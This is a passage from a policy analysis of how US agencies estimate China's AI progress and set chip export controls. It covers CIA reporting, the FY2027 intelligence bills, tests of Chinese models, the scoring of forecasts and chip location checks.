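A trigger for tighter controls is useful only if everyone can tell when it has been met. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao. Bloomberg had already reported Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Tao's account leaves unclear whether confirmation would require an inspection, an intelligence report or a criminal conviction.

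Thresholds also need regular review because algorithms improve. If training efficiency rises sixfold in a year, 760 H100s will be able to do what about 4,600 could do a year earlier. BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, which gives it an early chance to change the threshold. After that, it should review the threshold at least once a year.

Frequent reviews give companies and foreign governments more chances to lobby. Officials released the H20 as part of a trade deal, without any public sign that the threat had changed. Congress could prevent such releases by writing a restriction into law, as the AI Overwatch Act would do for Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. But at the same sixfold rate, a chip could train models almost 15 times as demanding by the end of that period.

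Triggers set in law would limit political bargaining while allowing the policy to change. ICLE similarly recommends that officials state their forecasts openly and set clear measures for judging them. Officials would also have to say in advance what happens if a review date passes without a decision. If they think a missed threat would cost four times as much as a needless control, the control should stay in force unless a review puts p below 0.2. If they think the two costs are equal, the control should expire unless a review puts p above 0.5.

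## What would improve the estimates?

Triggers and review dates depend on the quality of the estimates behind them. Agencies and Congress have started or proposed reforms that address different causes of error, including too little information about Chinese laboratories, too few specialists and no public check on old forecasts.

### More reporting on foreign technology

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. These reports can cover chips, cloud computing and research as well as AI, so the increase for AI alone is unclear.

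Accounts of the speech differ, but a doubling of technology reporting is the better-supported figure. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, also reports a doubling and adds that the CIA tripled its open-source reporting on emerging technology. But a table in the post gives a "200% increase" in technology reporting, which would mean it tripled. The blogger may have confused the two figures or written 200% to mean a doubling, which is a 100% increase.

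More reports don't necessarily make an estimate much better. If analysts average the chip counts from several independent and equally good sources, doubling the number of sources reduces the random error by about 29%. If all the new reports come from the same engineer, the error may not fall at all. More money didn't prevent surprises either. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) notes that the CIA had more than doubled its budget for work on China by 2024, but in 2026 Axios reported that Chinese models had caught up faster than the agencies anticipated.

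The most valuable new reports would come from people inside Chinese laboratories, because neither satellites nor public tests can measure an unreleased model. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical collection cheaper and disinformation easier to produce. But Ellis said in 2025 that surveillance technology had made traditional spying much harder, according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*. Both may be right, in which case agencies will need human sources more and have more trouble recruiting them.

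### Faster purchases and more technical staff

The CIA is trying to cut the time it takes to buy technology to six months, from as long as three years. Ratcliffe said the agency had appointed a procurement executive, let officials closer to the work approve purchases and opened an office to give companies a single point of contact.

At the old seven-month doubling time, an AI system that takes three years to reach an analyst can finish tasks only about a 35th as long as those the newest system can finish. With a six-month wait, the fraction is more than half. Faster purchases therefore give analysts a current American model to compare with a Chinese one and better tools for translating and sorting Chinese papers. The CIA still learns nothing from them about models that Chinese companies keep private.

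The CIA also wants more staff who understand the technology, but Ellis described this as a goal for five years from now, which is a long time in AI. He said in September that the agency was meeting all its hiring goals and bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, according to MeriTalk. Operations officers recruit spies, though, so a larger class doesn't necessarily mean the CIA has more people who can judge how a foreign laboratory trained its model.

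### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate intelligence committees have each approved a bill that would change how agencies deal with AI. The Senate committee passed its bill 14 to 3 on 20 May, and the House committee passed its own on 20 July. As of early August, the full Senate had not yet voted on its committee's bill. The two chambers have until early January to agree on a single text.

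The table covers some of the smaller provisions. It draws on the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the House Intelligence Committee's summary of the House bill.

| Provision | Bill | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed figures for Congress on open-source budgets and staff | House | Neglect of public sources | Counting the money doesn't make analysts use the material |
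| A chief AI officer for the intelligence community | House | Poor coordination in adopting AI | The job is mainly about using AI, not judging foreign models |
| Regular review of the AI tests that agencies use | Senate | Tests that have become too easy | It doesn't require anyone to test Chinese models |
| One-year fellowships at technology companies | Senate | Too few specialists | Only ten people a year could take part |
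| A counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department | Senate | Export officials who lack intelligence | It might not open until 2028 |
| A three-year programme to share threat information with AI companies | Senate | Undetected theft and distillation | Congress would wait about three years for an evaluation |

Last year's House bill contained similar ideas for major reforms to open-source intelligence, but Congress left them out of the final version, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The Biden administration appointed a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, but it is unclear whether anyone holds the position now.

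The fellowships would be useful but small. Each of five agencies would send two employees a year, and each fellow would then owe the government two years of service. After three years, about 20 former fellows would be serving out that obligation across the five agencies.

The Commerce office would give export officials faster access to intelligence and let the department's experts, including those without a clearance, share what they know with the agencies. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the bill, called the office "a wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion of the Intelligence Community". The office would probably not have changed the Megaspeed case much, because Commerce officials already suspected the company.

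### An assessment before each export licence

The most important Senate provision for chip exports would require a written intelligence assessment at least 90 days before Commerce licenses a sale of AI technology, including advanced chips, chipmaking machines and the weights of American models. The National Intelligence Council would coordinate the assessment and send it to the president and the congressional intelligence committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it was "unaware of any formal mechanism" that ensured this already happened.

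This would delay decisions made for other reasons. If the provision had applied to the H20, Commerce could not have issued a licence until 12 October 2025, even if an assessment had been ready on the day Nvidia announced the government's promise. By then, officials would have seen Chinese regulators discourage companies from buying the chip.

The provision also has gaps. The assessments would focus on the buyer's country, including its export controls, its ties to China and Russia and the risk that it would pass the technology on. That would be useful for a sale to Malaysia, but the bill doesn't explicitly require an estimate of how many chips Huawei can make, which was the estimate that mattered most for the H200. It also doesn't cover changes to the rules, such as the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, or sales that need no licence, such as Megaspeed's purchases in 2024.

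The bill sets no minimum size, so even a licence for a few chips would need an assessment. The November rule created new licence requirements for five countries, which could mean a lot of paperwork. An exemption for small orders would reduce the paperwork, though smugglers could then split large orders into small ones.

### A smaller office with more to do

The National Intelligence Council would take on this work despite ODNI's staff losses in 2026. Long-range analysis is probably the most vulnerable to those losses, because officials notice at once if tomorrow's briefing is missing, but may not notice for years that nobody is studying China's future memory production. It is unclear how much long-range analysis ODNI has lost, but Congress could find out by asking how many papers the council wrote in 2025 and 2026 about developments more than two years away, and how many of the people who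 wrote them have left.

The Senate bill would shrink ODNI further by abolishing its innovation unit and chief data officer position and moving the National Intelligence University to the Defense Department. These changes might save money without harming AI estimates, but they would leave fewer people at ODNI to support new work.

The Pentagon may do some of the long-range thinking instead. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires it to create an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape its strategy for advanced AI and analyse how the technology is developing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The committee is the closest thing in the act to a forecasting body, but its main job is to advise one department on strategy and resources, not to produce dated forecasts of foreign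 AI that others can check.

### Early access to American models

President Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the best American models up to 30 days before release. Early access helps officials prepare for new abilities, such as hacking, before the public has them.

Early access also gives testers a baseline for judging foreign models. If they run an unreleased American model and a Chinese one on the same tasks, they get a more up-to-date estimate of the American lead. But in November, Anthropic's best public model was two to three months behind its best private one. Testers who see a model 30 days before release therefore still see it one to two months after the company reached that level and, other things being equal, would underestimate the American lead by that much.

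Analysts would learn more from the framework if companies also disclosed how much compute they had used and when each model first reached its final level of capability. Analysts could then judge what a Chinese laboratory might build with a given number of chips. Companies have good reason to resist this, because a leak could help their competitors. Even full access to American models would not show how long Chinese companies wait before releasing theirs.

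### Standing tests of Chinese models

CAISI already measures how far some Chinese models are behind. A standing programme would test every major Chinese model soon after release, using the same private tasks and the settings that suit each model best.

Regular tests would help analysts distinguish a trend from the normal rise and fall of the lag. If a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each is four months behind at release, the lag swings between four and eight months while its average stays at six.

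The government would need to run the models on its own computers where possible, because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests that CAISI could use. Running them is cheap compared with training a model, but the fiscal 2026 defence act bars the Defense Department, which includes half of the intelligence agencies, from using DeepSeek's models. The department can grant waivers for research and evaluation case by case, but a permanent waiver for isolated test computers would be faster.

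Publishing the scores would let outsiders check them, but testers should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

### Frequent estimates that someone scores

The Senate bill would write the standards in Directive 203 into law and make agencies measure how well their analysts follow them. This could make judgements clearer, but an analyst can follow every rule about wording and sources and still be wrong. The bill doesn't require agencies to compare forecasts with what happened.

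Scoring would do that. The table shows four invented forecasts of how far the best Chinese model would be behind.

| Forecast | Predicted lag (months) | Actual lag (months) | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| April | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| July | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| October | 8 | 7 | +1 |

The average error is +1.5 months, so these analysts tended to overestimate the American lead. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, is three months. An official who knew both figures could adjust the next forecast and judge how far to trust it.

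Four forecasts are too few to prove a bias, and small samples also make probabilities hard to check. If analysts give each of 20 independent events a 70% chance, about 14 should happen, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable. Only a much lower number, such as nine, would be good evidence of overconfidence. Forecasts about AI are also rarely independent, because one unexpectedly good model can make many of them wrong at once.

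Quarterly updates would produce scores faster than yearly updates and keep chip counts from becoming badly out of date. Each could be a page long, with the same few figures every time. They would also raise more false alarms and take analysts away from other work.

Scoring forecasts can penalize a good warning if it prevents the event it predicts. Analysts can partly avoid this by making a separate forecast for each policy, such as one of China's lag with H200 sales and one without, and scoring only the forecast for the policy that officials choose. They might also pick easy questions to improve their scores, so someone else should write the questions. Secrecy is less of an obstacle because agencies could show Congress the scores without publishing them.

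Both bills would ban intelligence staff from using secret information to trade on prediction markets. Prosecutors have accused a soldier of making more than $400,000 by betting on the timing of the raid that captured Venezuela's president. The House bill exempts authorised intelligence work, which seems to allow an internal forecasting market like the one the agencies closed in 2020.

### Letting outside experts see secrets

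Engineers at American AI companies could tell analysts whether a claim about a Chinese laboratory is plausible, but most cannot see the evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee supports faster clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which let someone see particular secrets without a full clearance. The committee expects this to "dramatically" improve the government's ability to identify foreign threats, but cites no trial or example.

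The CIA has begun sharing some top-secret intelligence on China's AI work with leading American companies to help them stay ahead of China, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (8 December 2026). The briefings appear to break with a long-standing policy against giving American companies foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage. They would improve estimates only if the companies' experts also told the CIA where its analysis was wrong.

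This kind of sharing has risks. More people could leak the secrets, and companies left out of the briefings could fairly complain. The experts may also have a stake in the answer, because a frightening estimate of China's progress can help their employers win contracts or weaken competitors. Agencies could reduce that problem by asking experts from several companies separately and including academics who have no such stake.

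Another Senate provision could make outside advice harder to get. It would stop ODNI from using its management funds to support analytic work by think tanks that take money from governments outside the Five Eyes. This would reduce foreign influence, but it would also exclude a research group with a Dutch or Japanese government grant, even if the group knew a great deal about chipmaking machines.

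### Chips that report their location

Some of the uncertainty about China's computing power comes from smuggling, which Ratcliffe seems to take seriously. On 5 December he welcomed congressional scrutiny of Nvidia over chips that may have reached China, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026).

A chip could help prove where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart describe how the servers would time each reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each message has to go there and back, so

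maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

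The weak point is the private key, a secret number inside the chip that proves which chip is answering. If someone extracts the key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this method is reliable. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres, but only where owners or governments let them in.

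Location checks would reveal only a chip's general area, which limits the loss of privacy. Some customers may still refuse to buy chips that report to an American company or government. The checks would do little about chips already smuggled, and nothing about Huawei's chips. They could confirm that a rented chip was in Malaysia, but not that a Chinese company was using it.

### Errors that would remain

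Some uncertainty comes from questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as how good DeepSeek's models would have been without distillation, or how many chips Huawei would have made if the United States had never restricted exports. Analysts can estimate the answers but can never check them against observations.

Other errors come from the difficulty of predicting discoveries. Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AI might match people at all mental tasks. A spy in the best Chinese laboratory could report what its researchers planned to try next month, but the researchers would not know whether it would work.

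Even a well-placed source might not hear about a model that only a small group uses, so a lack of reports does not prove that no such model exists.
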